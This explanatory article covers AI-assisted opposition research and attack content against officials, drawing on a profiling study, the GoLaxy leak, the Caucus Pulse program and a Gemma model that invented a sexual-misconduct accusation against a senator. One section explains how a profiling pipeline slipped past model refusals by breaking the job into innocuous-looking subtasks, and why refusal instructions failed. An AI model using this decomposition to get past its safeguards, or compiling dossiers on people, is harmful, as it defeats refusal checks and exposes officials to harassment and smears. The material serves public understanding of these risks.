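# AI-generated dossiers and attack content aimed at individual legislators and regulators

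## Political dossiers and what language models change

A dossier is a file on one named person, compiled from many sources for someone else to use. Candidates and parties have long kept dossiers on their opponents, and some lobbyists and companies keep them on the officials whose decisions affect their business. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now search the public record of a legislator or regulator, reduce it to a list of weak points, and draft articles, posts and complaints based on that list. Attack content is any material meant to damage a named official's standing, whether true or false, in text, images, audio or video.

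### Opposition research before AI

Opposition research is the collection of true, usually public facts that could hurt a political opponent. It is lawful and old. In the American presidential election of 1800, according to a Center for Public Integrity history of the practice, Thomas Jefferson's supporters searched John Adams's records for statements in favor of a "hereditary president" and a Senate with life tenure, and put them in pamphlets. Richard Nixon's aides and the Republican National Committee made the work routine in the early 1970s, with weekly reports on every Democratic candidate. By 1988, George H. W. Bush's campaign had 35 researchers investigating Michael Dukakis.

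Roll Call's *An Inside Look at the DCCC Research Department* (2012) describes the daily work of analysts at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's campaign arm for the House of Representatives. Its reporter sat in on private meetings there. The analysts, mostly in their twenties, used public documents such as roll-call votes, property assessments, court records and divorce decrees. They filed dozens of requests per candidate under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal agency records. They looked for mismatches, such as a candidate whose business took federal money the candidate had voted against. On the trips that followed, the research director brought doughnuts for the archive secretary on the second day, and one deputy always got a haircut, on the theory that the town barber usually knows everything.

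This work took a lot of staff time. The department had 25 people, spent eight weeks on each target, and produced "research books" averaging 250 to 350 pages. It expected to finish as many as 78 in that election cycle, which would be about twelve years of work for one person if a single analyst wrote each book. Some of the work was wasted, as when the DCCC finished 1,200 pages on a congressman who retired the next day.

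Outside the parties, what researchers find depends on their budget. Ralph Northam had already been elected governor of Virginia when a racist photograph in a 1984 medical-school yearbook caused a scandal, though he denied being in the picture. In Campaigns & Elections' *Why Didn’t Ralph Northam’s Yearbook Photo Surface Earlier?*, Will Caskey, a Democratic researcher, explained that most Democratic statewide campaigns pay $10,000 to $12,000 for a report, which buys about five weeks of work. That is enough time to check news clips, votes, financial disclosures, the usual court and property records and some social media, but not to search yearbooks, student newspapers and microfilm or visit several courthouses. Most of Caskey's clients ask for less searching at a lower price.

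Researchers then leak their findings to reporters, or campaigns use them in advertisements and mail. US law bars party committees from coordinating with outside groups, including super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates. The committees therefore publish their research openly so that outside groups can use it. Roll Call's *Parties publish dirty laundry so the right people can air it* (2020) traced one example. On March 26 the DCCC posted a 95-page book whose key findings described a New Mexico Republican as a lobbyist, and on May 26 an outside group broadcast an ad with that description. Each book opens with a warning that users must verify every claim against the original documents before repeating it.

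Opposition researchers prefer to get their findings into news coverage rather than paid ads. James Pinkerton, who supervised Bush's 35 researchers, told the Center for Public Integrity that true opposition research is "probably 5 or 10 times more effective than paid media". That is a practitioner's guess, but it explains why researchers put so much effort into persuading journalists. More recently, they have also tried to reach influencers. In Campaigns & Elections' *Why Oppo Researchers Are Trading 1,500-Page Reports for TikTok-Savvy Strategies*, Ryan Powers, a former Republican research director, described influencers as a new audience for the work.

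### One public record, four uses

Marta Quill is a fictional state senator who chairs the utilities committee. Her public financial disclosure lists shares in a power company, the public voting record shows that she voted for a bill that let power companies raise their rates, and a public property deed gives her home address.

An opposition researcher presents the shares and the vote together, attaches both documents, and leaves readers to judge whether Quill had a conflict of interest. A smear campaign is a coordinated effort to discredit a person with false, misleading or deceptively presented claims. Its organizers could use the same two documents, add the invented claim that the company bought the vote, and run the story on several websites made to look like local newspapers. The story would be persuasive because both documents are genuine.

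Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them. Sharing the property deed with an angry crowd is enough to qualify, even though the deed is accurate and anyone could have requested it from the county office. Almost nobody would have requested it, and posting it gives strangers a reason and a means to turn up at the house. Harassment is repeated conduct that frightens or wears down its target, and it doesn't require disclosing anything. A few hundred abusive messages a day about the rate vote would be harassment, even if every message described the vote correctly.

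| | Truth | Privacy | Openness about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition research | True, with documents | Mostly public records | Varies; the documents are open to checking |
| Smear campaign | False, or true details that mislead | Either | Usually hidden |
| Doxxing | Usually true | Exposes private details | Often anonymous |
| Harassment | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Either |

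Openness about the source is the weakest of these tests, because lawful research routinely fails it. In 2007 Barack Obama's campaign gave reporters a memo on Hillary Clinton on the condition that they not name its source, and was embarrassed when Clinton's campaign published it. Still, a reader can check a vote or a disclosure form without knowing who paid for the research. When no document supports a claim, its author's identity may be the only clue to whether to believe it, and two kinds of campaign hide that identity. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion while concealing who is behind it. Astroturfing makes a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public opinion.

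Some claims in dossiers fall between documented and false. The memos about Donald Trump that the former intelligence officer Christopher Steele wrote in 2016 are probably the best-known modern dossier. Steele regarded them as a starting point for investigation, but they were published the next year, unverified and without permission. The line between public and private is also unclear. One of the DCCC's analysts was delighted to discover a candidate's secret first marriage, which was a matter of public record but arguably private.

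The profession rejects intimidation, partly for tactical reasons. In a recording by BTPM (2013), a trainer told novices not to lie about what they were doing and warned that "the last thing you want to do is intimidate somebody", because a scene in a courthouse takes attention away from the candidate's message.

### Why legislators and regulators are unusual targets

The law makes far more of an official's life public than a private person's. Votes, donations, investments, office expenses and travel are public so that citizens can look for the kind of conflict that Quill's record contains. Obama, defending the use of researchers, called issue-based opposition research "essential to democracy", and it is hard to see how voters could hold officials to account without something like it. American defamation law also protects critics of officials. A public official who sues must prove actual malice,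 meaning that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Any rule that stopped people from compiling files on officials would also stop a good deal of journalism.

Officials, unlike most celebrities, make decisions that can be worth a fortune to a company, so people outside electoral politics have a reason to pay for research on them in the middle of a term. Roll Call's *Lobbyists Use Campaign-Style Opposition Research to Turn Tables on Rivals* (2013) described a small trade of this kind in Washington. One firm prepared for congressional hearings as it would for a candidate debate, researching the members and witnesses and having a researcher check statements as they were made. Lobbyists used lawmakers' own financial disclosures against them, and preferred to hand the findings quietly to a lawmaker of the other party. Lobbying disclosure laws did not cover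 the work. Most lobbyists said they did not use such research, and some thought it poisoned the process. Because the work was secret, nobody outside the trade can say how common it was.

Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist who went to prison for corruption, told the same reporter about a tactic that had little to do with reputation. Junior staff would find out what else an opposing member of Congress cared about or had trouble with, and the team would then stir that up. Members and their aides have limited time, so a lawmaker who is busy with another problem has less time for the bill.

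Companies have kept files on policymakers in Europe as well. Under a 2013 agreement with the chemical company Monsanto, the public relations firm FleishmanHillard compiled data on more than 200 politicians, journalists, scientists, activists and farmers involved in the debate over renewing the European license for the herbicide glyphosate. According to BDK Advokati's *CNIL refuses to let Monsanto off the hook*, the file rated each person from 1 to 5 for influence, credibility and support for Monsanto, with space for comments. Bloomberg's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media* reported that the French privacy regulator fined Monsanto €400,000 for keeping the data without telling the people concerned. The file was made for lobbying, and nothing in these accounts points to a smear, but the same ratings would be just as useful to an attacker.

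Regulators are in some ways more exposed than legislators. An agency official who drafts a rule on pesticides or software often lacks an elected politician's campaign staff, party and long practice at answering attacks.

### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous quantity of text, to produce more text that fits whatever it receives. During training, software adjusts the strength of billions of internal connections, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The finished model holds patterns rather than a library of documents, so it can produce a fabrication, a false statement presented as fact, often called a hallucination. On its own, it also finds little about most officials, because they are not famous enough to have left much trace in its weights. *Profiling for Pennies*,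 a 2026 study of automated profiling and one of the few works to test the effect of web access directly, found that models without it turned up almost nothing about their targets.

Web search removes that limit, because the model can write from pages it has just retrieved. An AI agent can also plan its own searches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, describes agents as models that plan and act in steps with much less human help, using tools such as memory and a web browser. Given Quill's name and one instruction, an agent could find the disclosure form, notice the power company, look up the bills that affected it, and check how Quill voted. Each search depends on the previous result, and this part of the work used to need an analyst.

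Political firms already sell AI tools for opposition research. In January 2026 the Democratic super PAC American Bridge 21st Century (2026) put its research on 37 Republicans online, with an agent that searches the files and summarizes them with links to the originals. Users can also connect their own chatbots. In Campaigns & Elections' *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research*, the founder of Civly, a startup in the same business, says its software does in minutes what takes people days, and can turn an opponent's new post into a script for an attack ad. These descriptions come from the sellers, but academic studies have measured the cost of an automated profile at under three dollars, and as low as 14 cents in *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a test on 14 people's social media. These profiles don't include the court files and property records that Caskey's $10,000 bought, so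 the comparison is inexact, but the difference in cost is very large.

With language models, reading, writing and translating text take little effort. Graphika's *Reports & White Papers* include an August 2025 investigation of a network that used AI tools to recycle Chinese state-media reports in several languages. Related models generate pictures and voices, including deepfakes, which show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Tailoring a message to each reader takes almost no extra effort, but it may not make the message much more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report* found that personalization added about three percentage points to persuasion in some studies and little or nothing in others.

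The evidence on automated collection is also narrow. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the research, found that a group of studies had used only English-language pages on the open web, and that none had tested pages manipulated to mislead the collector. How well the method works on a legislator in Jakarta or Warsaw is mostly unknown.

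Companies that run models can restrict such work through usage policies, which set out what customers may do with the models, and through refusals, in which a model declines a request. Neither binds someone using an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it without the developer's supervision.

Other parts of compiling a dossier are almost as hard as before. A model cannot read records that nobody has put online, and secrets stay out of reach unless somebody leaks or steals them. *Researchers quest for dirt on Republicans* (Elliott, 2016) describes how, when Ohio's governor John Kasich ran for president, researchers in a building in Westerville, Ohio, fed memos and handwritten notes from his years as a legislator through mobile scanners. Software can now read those scans in seconds, but a person still has to go to the building and scan the papers.

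Reaching an audience is also expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that distributing content often costs more than making it, and that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little sign that people shared the material widely. But an attack on an official doesn't need a large audience. One reporter, ethics board or committee chair may be enough, and a persuasive document can reach any of them by email.

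Credible dossiers are harder to produce cheaply because their claims have to be checked. American Bridge itself warns that ordinary chatbots hallucinate and misunderstand context. Joe Pounder, a former research director of the Republican National Committee, says in Campaigns & Elections' *From the War Room to AI* that AI can take over rote tasks but a seasoned researcher is still better at detecting tone and intention. A campaign that wants its findings to withstand a reporter's questions must therefore pay people to check the original documents, and that labor becomes a larger share of the cost as other work gets cheaper. Someone who does not care whether the claims are true can skip this step. AI therefore probably saves the most money in smear campaigns, and on targets such as county commissioners and mid-level regulators who were never worth eight weeks of an analyst's time.

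## How a model compiles a profile of an official

An automated profile starts from a name and an office. For Marta Quill, the fictional state senator, those two facts are enough to identify her and the bodies that publish records about her. *Profiling for Pennies*, a May 2026 study by researchers at Zhejiang University and Chongqing University, likewise started with only a full name and an employer. Its system, IcebergExplorer, connects a language model to a search engine and a tool for downloading web pages. The system handles each stage separately, so it is a useful guide to the whole process.

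### From a name to a profile

The model first writes search queries from the name and the office, then writes new queries based on the results. If Quill's official biography mentions that she used to run a hardware store, the model next searches for the store, its lawsuits and its former partners. At the end of each round, the model lists what is still missing and searches for it in the next round. The program continues until it reaches a preset limit, while a person searching for Quill's name usually gives up after a page or two of results.

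Most search results are useless, and downloading all of them would be slow and expensive. IcebergExplorer scores the short preview of each result on whether it concerns the right person, adds anything new and comes from a site that looks like a good source. It downloads only the pages that score well and keeps only the passages about the target.

Data brokers have already gathered some of the information for a profile. People-search sites sell addresses, phone numbers and property records. In 2024 the data privacy company Incogni searched dozens of these sites for 437 members of the House of Representatives and found personal data for sale on 329, about three-quarters, according to The Washington Times (2024). Incogni sells a service that removes such data, so it had an interest in a high number, but it excluded matches it could not verify. Deleting old posts gives officials limited protection,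 because web archives and mirror sites often keep copies.

The search for Quill may also turn up a dentist of the same name two counties away, with a tax lien and an angry former business partner. Separating the two women's records is the most delicate stage because every later search builds on what the program has already accepted. One mistaken match can add the dentist's address, lawsuits and relatives to the profile. IcebergExplorer checks each source's preview and then its downloaded text, and keeps a list of facts that it adds to, corrects or deletes as evidence comes in. Matching is easy when a name or username is unusual, but much harder for a name like John Smith. Officials are easier to match than most people because their district, party and dates in office help distinguish them from others with the same name. But the web also has a lot of partisan writing about officials, so a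 page about the right senator may still contain false information.

Once the records are sorted, the model can infer facts that no page states. *Profiling for Pennies* gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are common in Melbourne, and the television series indicates when the blogger was at school. From these and one other clue, a model can infer that the blogger is a woman between 45 and 50 who lives in Melbourne. Similar reasoning about Quill's likes and follows on social media could suggest which faction of her party she privately prefers. These inferences are guesses even when they are right, and a profile can easily list them beside documented facts without marking the difference.

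The last stage combines sources into claims that no single source contains. One volunteer in the study had a personal homepage that linked to a social media account about hobbies. No single post was sensitive, but together the posts placed the volunteer in cafés near work in one city, in a second city at weekends, and regularly in expensive restaurants in both. The program inferred the weekly commute, the location of the family home and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was deeply shocked.

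In politics, aggregation is often much simpler. Connecting Quill's power company shares with her vote on rates takes only two documents, and the connection is real. If a model then writes that Quill voted for the bill to make money, it has added a motive that neither document supports. A model instructed to find something damaging may make that claim where a careful researcher would not.

To turn a profile into a dossier that could be used against Quill, someone would also have to pick out the few facts that would hurt. The researchers built IcebergExplorer to find as many true, public facts about a person as possible, and it gives a school prize the same weight as a bankruptcy. Language models can also attempt to select the damaging facts, but *Profiling for Pennies* did not test how well they do it.

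### What "Profiling for Pennies" measured

The study sorts personal information into three tiers by how hard it is to uncover. The first is direct identifiers, such as an email address, which anyone can find with a keyword search. The second is contextually inferred information, such as the Melbourne blogger's age, which a program has to work out from a text. The third is "aggregated mosaic information", meaning patterns, such as the volunteer's commute, that appear only when an agent combines several sources.

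In a survey of 60 people, respondents considered the invasion of privacy more severe at each deeper tier. Their answers on whether investigating public information is an invasion at all were spread across the entire scale. People would probably disagree even more about a senator, whose record is meant to be public.

For the main experiment, the researchers randomly selected 30 people who had first-authored papers at a recent computer science conference and obtained their consent. Human reviewers checked every fact and link the programs produced. For comparison, three computer science doctoral students did the same profiling by hand. In another test, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations checked profiles of themselves.

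| Profiler | Time per person | Facts per person | Accurate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctoral students | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% | – |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 5 minutes | 9 | 92% | 0% |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% | 3% |
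| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1, on the volunteers | 6 minutes | 68 | 92% | 0% |

According to the study's summary, the profiles were more than 90% accurate, took less than 10 minutes and cost less than $3. Those figures come from different runs. The researchers give the $3 cost for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes per person, longer than the students. The GPT-4o run took about five minutes, but the model refused the task for nearly a third of the targets. The volunteers' profiles were quick and accurate, but the researchers report no cost for them. The general picture changes little, since all the runs were fast and cheap by the standards of political research.

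Even at 93% accuracy, a profile with 96 facts contains about seven false ones, while the students' shorter lists contained none. GPT-4.1's profiles of the academics had about 21 false facts each. The same model was much more accurate on the volunteers, perhaps because they were different people or because they marked their own profiles. Accuracy also varied by type of personal information. In one of the study's 17 categories, 98% of the facts from Gemini were correct, compared with 21% of those from GPT-4.1.

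*Profiling for Pennies* calls the three students "human experts" and concludes that its system surpasses them. The students were presumably good at searching the web, but they spent 18 minutes on each person, while a professional opposition researcher spends weeks. The comparison does show that the software collects about six times as many facts as a capable person can in one short session, though it gets some of them wrong. That is good value for someone who only wants leads and intends to follow up two or three of them.

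*Profiling for Pennies* did not study officials as a group. The researchers chose academics because they have rich, well-organized public records, and describe the results as close to a worst case for privacy. A member of Congress has a much larger public record than a young computer scientist, so a program would have more to find, but more of that material is spin, satire or attack. The paper does not show whether the results would be better or worse for officials. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones probably do the mechanical parts of the work better.

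The researchers also tested the profiles by having a model write headlines for each of the 30 volunteers. Some headlines were based on IcebergExplorer's full profile of the volunteer, and others on less information or none. The volunteers picked the ones they found more attractive, without knowing which were which. The headlines based on the full profile won between 80% and 97% of the votes, depending on which headlines they were compared with. This is evidence that a profile helps to catch its subject's attention, which matters to anyone who wants to deceive or lobby an official directly. The test provides little evidence about whether a profile would help to turn other people against that official.

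#### The defenses that failed

Google's Deep Research product, in which Gemini carries out many searches and writes a report, refused to profile any of the 30 academics. Inside IcebergExplorer, the same underlying model refused only about one request in thirty, probably because each request looks like ordinary office work. IcebergExplorer has the model rate a search result, shorten a page or update a list, without ever explicitly requesting a profile.

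The researchers then gave the models a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks and tested it on hundreds of operations at each of four stages. They counted even a garbled answer as a success for the defense, but the instruction still failed every time for three of the four models. The fourth, GPT-4o, resisted about 7% of the operations at the stage that draws conclusions and none at the others.

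They also tried a defense in which targets hide text in their personal web pages to distract the model or feed it invented facts. At best, it succeeded 0.23% of the time. This defense would do almost nothing for an official, though a web team could set it up in an afternoon, and it would not affect pages that other people write.

The remaining proposals are for publishers of the information, and the researchers did not test them in the same way. Publishers could stop linking a person's accounts to each other, use initials instead of full names where possible, and remove hidden data from files. Of 49 images that the program collected in one run, seven still contained hidden data such as the camera model and, in some cases, the location. A parliament could remove such data from its photographs, but it could hardly replace a legislator's name with initials in the voting record.

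Some of the volunteers used their profiles to find where the information came from, asked the original publishers to erase it, and got it removed, along with the copies. Officials could do the same with a forgotten club newsletter or an old directory entry. But erasing records of votes, donations and financial disclosures would defeat the purpose of publishing them.

### The price of profiling every legislator

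In 2023 the researcher Julian Hazell used the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalized phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into opening something harmful, for more than 600 British members of Parliament. The models used public biographical information, and each message cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell did not send the emails. His work was an early demonstration that a model could cover an entire parliament, although its profiles were thin compared with IcebergExplorer's.

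At $3 a person, profiles of all 535 members of Congress would cost $1,605. Profiles for the 7,386 seats in the 50 state legislatures would cost about $22,000. An organization could profile every federal and state legislator for less than $24,000, roughly what a statewide campaign would pay for two of the five-week reports that Will Caskey described. At 21 minutes a profile, one copy of the program would need about eight days for Congress and three and a half months for the states. A hundred copies running at once would finish the whole job in little more than a day.

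The $3 covers only the AI company's charge for using its model, so the total leaves out search fees, failed runs and the cost of building and maintaining the software. It also assumes that profiling a legislator takes no more work than profiling a young academic. Senior members of Congress appear in many thousands of articles, so their profiles would probably cost several times as much if the program read a similar share of the material. Obtaining records that exist only on paper would cost extra.

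The biggest cost left out is checking the facts. If a researcher needs two minutes to verify each fact and earns $30 an hour, both generous assumptions, a profile of 96 facts takes more than three hours to check. Checking a profile of every member would cost about $51,000 for Congress, some thirty times the charge for the model, and about $710,000 for the state legislatures. *Profiling for Pennies* limited each test to 30 people because checking some 8,000 facts for one tool was so laborious.

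The set of profiles for Congress would contain about 51,000 statements. At the error rate of the Gemini run, 3,600 of them would be false if no one checked them. Many of the errors would be harmless, such as a wrong graduation year, but others, such as an invented crime, lead to disputes over who is to blame.

The DCCC planned at most 78 research books for a whole election cycle, so it had to choose its targets before investigating them. Someone with $24,000 can use a model to profile everyone first and decide later whom to attack, perhaps on the day a committee schedules a vote. Unchecked profiles are good enough for this, because the user has to verify only the few facts that turn out to matter.

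### GoLaxy's files on Americans

The best-known evidence that a foreign organization has built such profiles comes from a leak. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former US defense technology official who now works at Vanderbilt University, received a link to Chinese documents that appeared to come from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. Goldstein used a language model to roughly translate passages, then asked Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to study the documents. Benson was very skeptical at first.

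The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes 399 pages of technical diagrams, slides and internal briefings. According to the documents, GoLaxy collects millions of pieces of data from social media, builds psychological profiles of individuals, and then uses DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to run invented online personas that fit the person they are meant to persuade. According to Benson, the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, and the documents mention ties to military and civilian intelligence.

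The files include profiles of about 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 members of Congress, more than a fifth of Congress. The Record says that the 117 are Republicans and that the company also profiled thousands of right-wing influencers. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* gives the same number without mentioning a party. An all-Republican list would suggest that somebody had chosen the party then in power or its supporters as an audience, whereas a mixed list could be little more than an index of prominent people.

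The documents show that GoLaxy collected information for the profiles and had a method that could use it, but they are much weaker evidence of what the company did with the profiles. Vanderbilt's researchers read them as showing operations in Hong Kong, in support of the 2020 national security law, and in Taiwan before the 2024 election. The Record says only that the personas were "possibly" at work in the United States. No account of the files identifies an American legislator whom the company tried to influence or discredit. The files also do not show an attack on a named politician like the one a ChatGPT user planned against Japan's prime minister.

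GoLaxy denied the claims about its work, including those about Hong Kong and Taiwan. When The New York Times asked the company for comment, Goldstein and Benson saw pages disappear from its website, including a whole section on its relationships with the government. The deletions look suspicious, though a company that only wanted to avoid publicity might have done the same. A contractor also has reasons to exaggerate its abilities in slides for officials who might hire it. Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public. Goldstein and Benson have since released the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others can examine the evidence.

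#### "Digital twins" of Congress

At a conference organized by the newspaper The Hill in July 2026, Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, claimed that the Chinese government was deploying "digital twins" of every member of Congress to manipulate American politics. A digital twin in this sense is a model that imitates one person. Unlike a profile, which lists what is known about Quill, a twin would be used to predict how Quill would answer a question or vote on a bill.

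In *Has China cloned your congressman?*, a Spectator opinion article otherwise sympathetic to the warning, Garely writes that Cammack offered no evidence. The GoLaxy files slightly support the claim, since they suggest that a Chinese company with government ties has collected data on some members. The files cover at least 117 people rather than all 535 members of Congress, and accounts of them describe profiles of members and invented personas, but no working replicas of members.

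The technology is more plausible than the allegation. In April 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and two technology companies published *Toward a digital twin of US Congress*. They collected every tweet sitting members posted during their terms, updated the archive daily, and gave language models each politician's tweets. According to Garely, the models wrote tweets that were "largely indistinguishable" from the real ones. The researchers also used the models to predict roll-call votes and estimate which members might break with their party.

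Predicting how members of Congress will vote is usually easy, because most of them vote with their party most of the time. The few votes on which a member hesitates are harder to predict, and public posts may be a poor guide to them. As Garely admits, a model trained on a politician's public statements reproduces the image that advisers have carefully constructed. Garely still expects such models to be useful, for instance to a diplomat rehearsing a negotiation or a blackmailer guessing which threat would work. These uses are speculation so far, and a model would not reveal any secret that was not in its data.

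### American Bridge and Caucus Pulse

The documented systems in the United States are more modest and easier to inspect. The AI agent in American Bridge's public archive works only on files that the super PAC's own researchers compiled, so it skips the riskiest stages of automated profiling, which are searching the open web and telling apart people who share a name. It can still misread a document, but users can check its answer against the original, which it links to.

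American Bridge started the project to distribute its research more widely. In Politico's *How a Democratic heavyweight is using AI in the midterms* (2026), the group's president, Pat Dennis, said that a shortage of research had not been the problem in recent elections. Dennis said swing voters get their information "very ambiently", a little at a time from many places. The group's announcement lists journalists, campaign advertisements, influencers and friends' posts among those places. A podcaster will not read a 300-page research book, but may ask a chatbot what a candidate has said about Medicare. American Bridge has in effect given people with no training in opposition research access to the results, and has published the material under its own name.

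Speed is another attraction. The founder of Civly, a startup that sells AI opposition research, complained to Campaigns & Elections that Democrats were always "talking about things that happened four days ago". In a spring 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones said they used AI every day, though the question covered all kinds of work.

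Caucus Pulse came to light by accident in November 2026, when The Washington Sun found the program's source code in a public online repository. A staffer for House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had built it largely with Anthropic's model Claude and had paid the social network X for posts from hundreds of accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists. The story appeared one day after House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11.

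*Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), citing the Sun, reports that Caucus Pulse went through 114,647 posts in about six weeks, or some 2,700 a day. At ten seconds per post, one person would need a full working day, seven days a week, to read them all. The program tracked factions among House Democrats, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries, and logged which colleagues defended him. It also drafted one-line insults for him to use against Republicans.

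Much of this is routine in any political office. Jason Goldman, who was chief digital officer in Barack Obama's White House, called the tool "probably a good idea depending on implementation" and noted that collecting press clippings is an established job. Flagging racist abuse of a politician is also useful. The log of defenders is different because it records individual loyalty, and party leaders influence committee seats, campaign money and which bills reach the floor. A legislator might have stayed silent when Jeffries came under attack for an innocent reason, such as being on an airplane, but a log based only on posts would not include that reason.

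Caucus Pulse also produced policy advice. After a former Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning about AI, it generated a memo that recommended congressional hearings and oversight "rather than a bill". The memo suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating the researcher's concerns, because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. The staffer had built the program with Anthropic's own model, but nothing in the reports indicates that the model was biased in the company's favor. Many human political aides would also have advised against offending a donor.

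Jeffries's office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. His spokesperson, Christie Stephenson, called it "a short-lived experiment with AI in a personal capacity" and said that it had used no official resources and that the office was dealing with the matter internally. *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* (Walker, 2026) reports that the program's own files describe its user as a "research analyst in the House Democratic Leader's research and writing shop". The two descriptions are compatible, since someone with that job can experiment at home, but the program's tasks were very close to the job.

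The office also told the Sun that House rules allow staff to use AI for official work, including monitoring and collating public information. If so, another office could openly build the same program. Jeffries's office has spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools since January 2025. The money and skill required wouldn't stop any of the other 434 House offices, or a lobbyist who wanted a similar log of how members talk about a client.

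## When the profile is false

A model can add an invented crime to an official's profile even if nobody wants it to, and the person who requested the profile may have no way to tell the false entry from the true ones.

### How a model invents misconduct

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The text it learned from includes accounts of thousands of political scandals, which tend to follow the same outline of a campaign, an aide who comes forward and a denial. If someone asks whether Marta Quill took bribes, the model can follow that outline even if it has almost no information about her. Once it has written that a former aide accused Quill, the likely next words are the aide's job, the year and the amount. Each detail fits the last, so the story is coherent even though none of it happened.

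AI-generated profiles are most likely to be false when the person is obscure. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about things that do not exist, cites research showing that models fabricate more about subjects that appear rarely in their training text, and that training encourages them to answer even when they are uncertain. Most officials appear rarely in that text, and details about even fairly prominent people can be rare too. When *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) tested three popular chatbots on the dissertation of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, none gave the right title or year.

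A question can itself introduce a false allegation. "How did voters react to Quill's bribery case?" presupposes that there was a case, whereas "Has Quill been accused of bribery?" can be answered no. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the small model Minerva-7B, found that a falsehood persisted when the question presupposed it, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France", but not when the prompt asserted the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth.

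*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how models answer questions about roughly 13,000 claims in health, science and general knowledge. The questions ranged from neutral ones to demands for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In nearly half, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning, made a small error while assembling evidence, and then built on the error. About 12% contained evidence the model had made up, almost always because the user had requested a report or article supporting the claim. Someone who wants attack content on an official is likely to make that kind of request.

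*HALoGEN* (2025) compared models' errors with their training text and found that some false claims were garbled versions of something in that text, while others had no source in it. About 72% of the software packages one model invented appeared somewhere in training text, often with a different meaning. When models invented meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared together in the text. The models also gave US senators the wrong schools, even though senators' educations are well documented.

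A model can generate a link the same way it generates a sentence. The address of a news article usually consists of the newspaper's name, a date and a few words from the headline, which makes it easy to imitate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten models and research agents cited in answers on finance, science and technology. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, so they had probably never existed. All ten systems came from major companies, and most had web search. Google's Deep Research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's equivalent.

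The problem of dead links is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. But the tool can only check that a page exists, so it won't catch an invented accusation that cites a real page about something else.

### Marsha Blackburn and Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned Google vice president Markham Erickson about the company's open-weight Gemma models at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on October 29, 2025. Gemma had produced false criminal allegations about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had sued Google, along with a claim that Blackburn had publicly defended him. Erickson replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was "working hard to mitigate them".

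The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a second fabrication. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma invented an accusation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign for the state senate and gave links to news articles in support. Blackburn wrote that nobody had made such an accusation and that the accuser did not exist. Her campaign had been in 1998, and the links led to error pages and unrelated articles. She called the answer defamation and gave Google a week to explain how it arose, why Google's safeguards had failed and how the company would remove the material.

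The question was not especially leading, since Gemma could have answered no. Instead it produced a story with a year, an accuser and apparent sources, which is more detail than many true accusations include. The wrong year was the easiest error to find, but only for a reader who already knew when Blackburn had run or thought to look it up.

Google responded on X on the night of October 31. Its post did not address the details of Senator Blackburn's letter, according to a TechCrunch article that her office reprinted in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025). Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its website for building AI applications. Users of the site have to state that they are developers, according to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*. Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers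 and never meant it for factual questions, Nusca (2025) reported in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*. The company removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers through an API, which connects their own software to the model.

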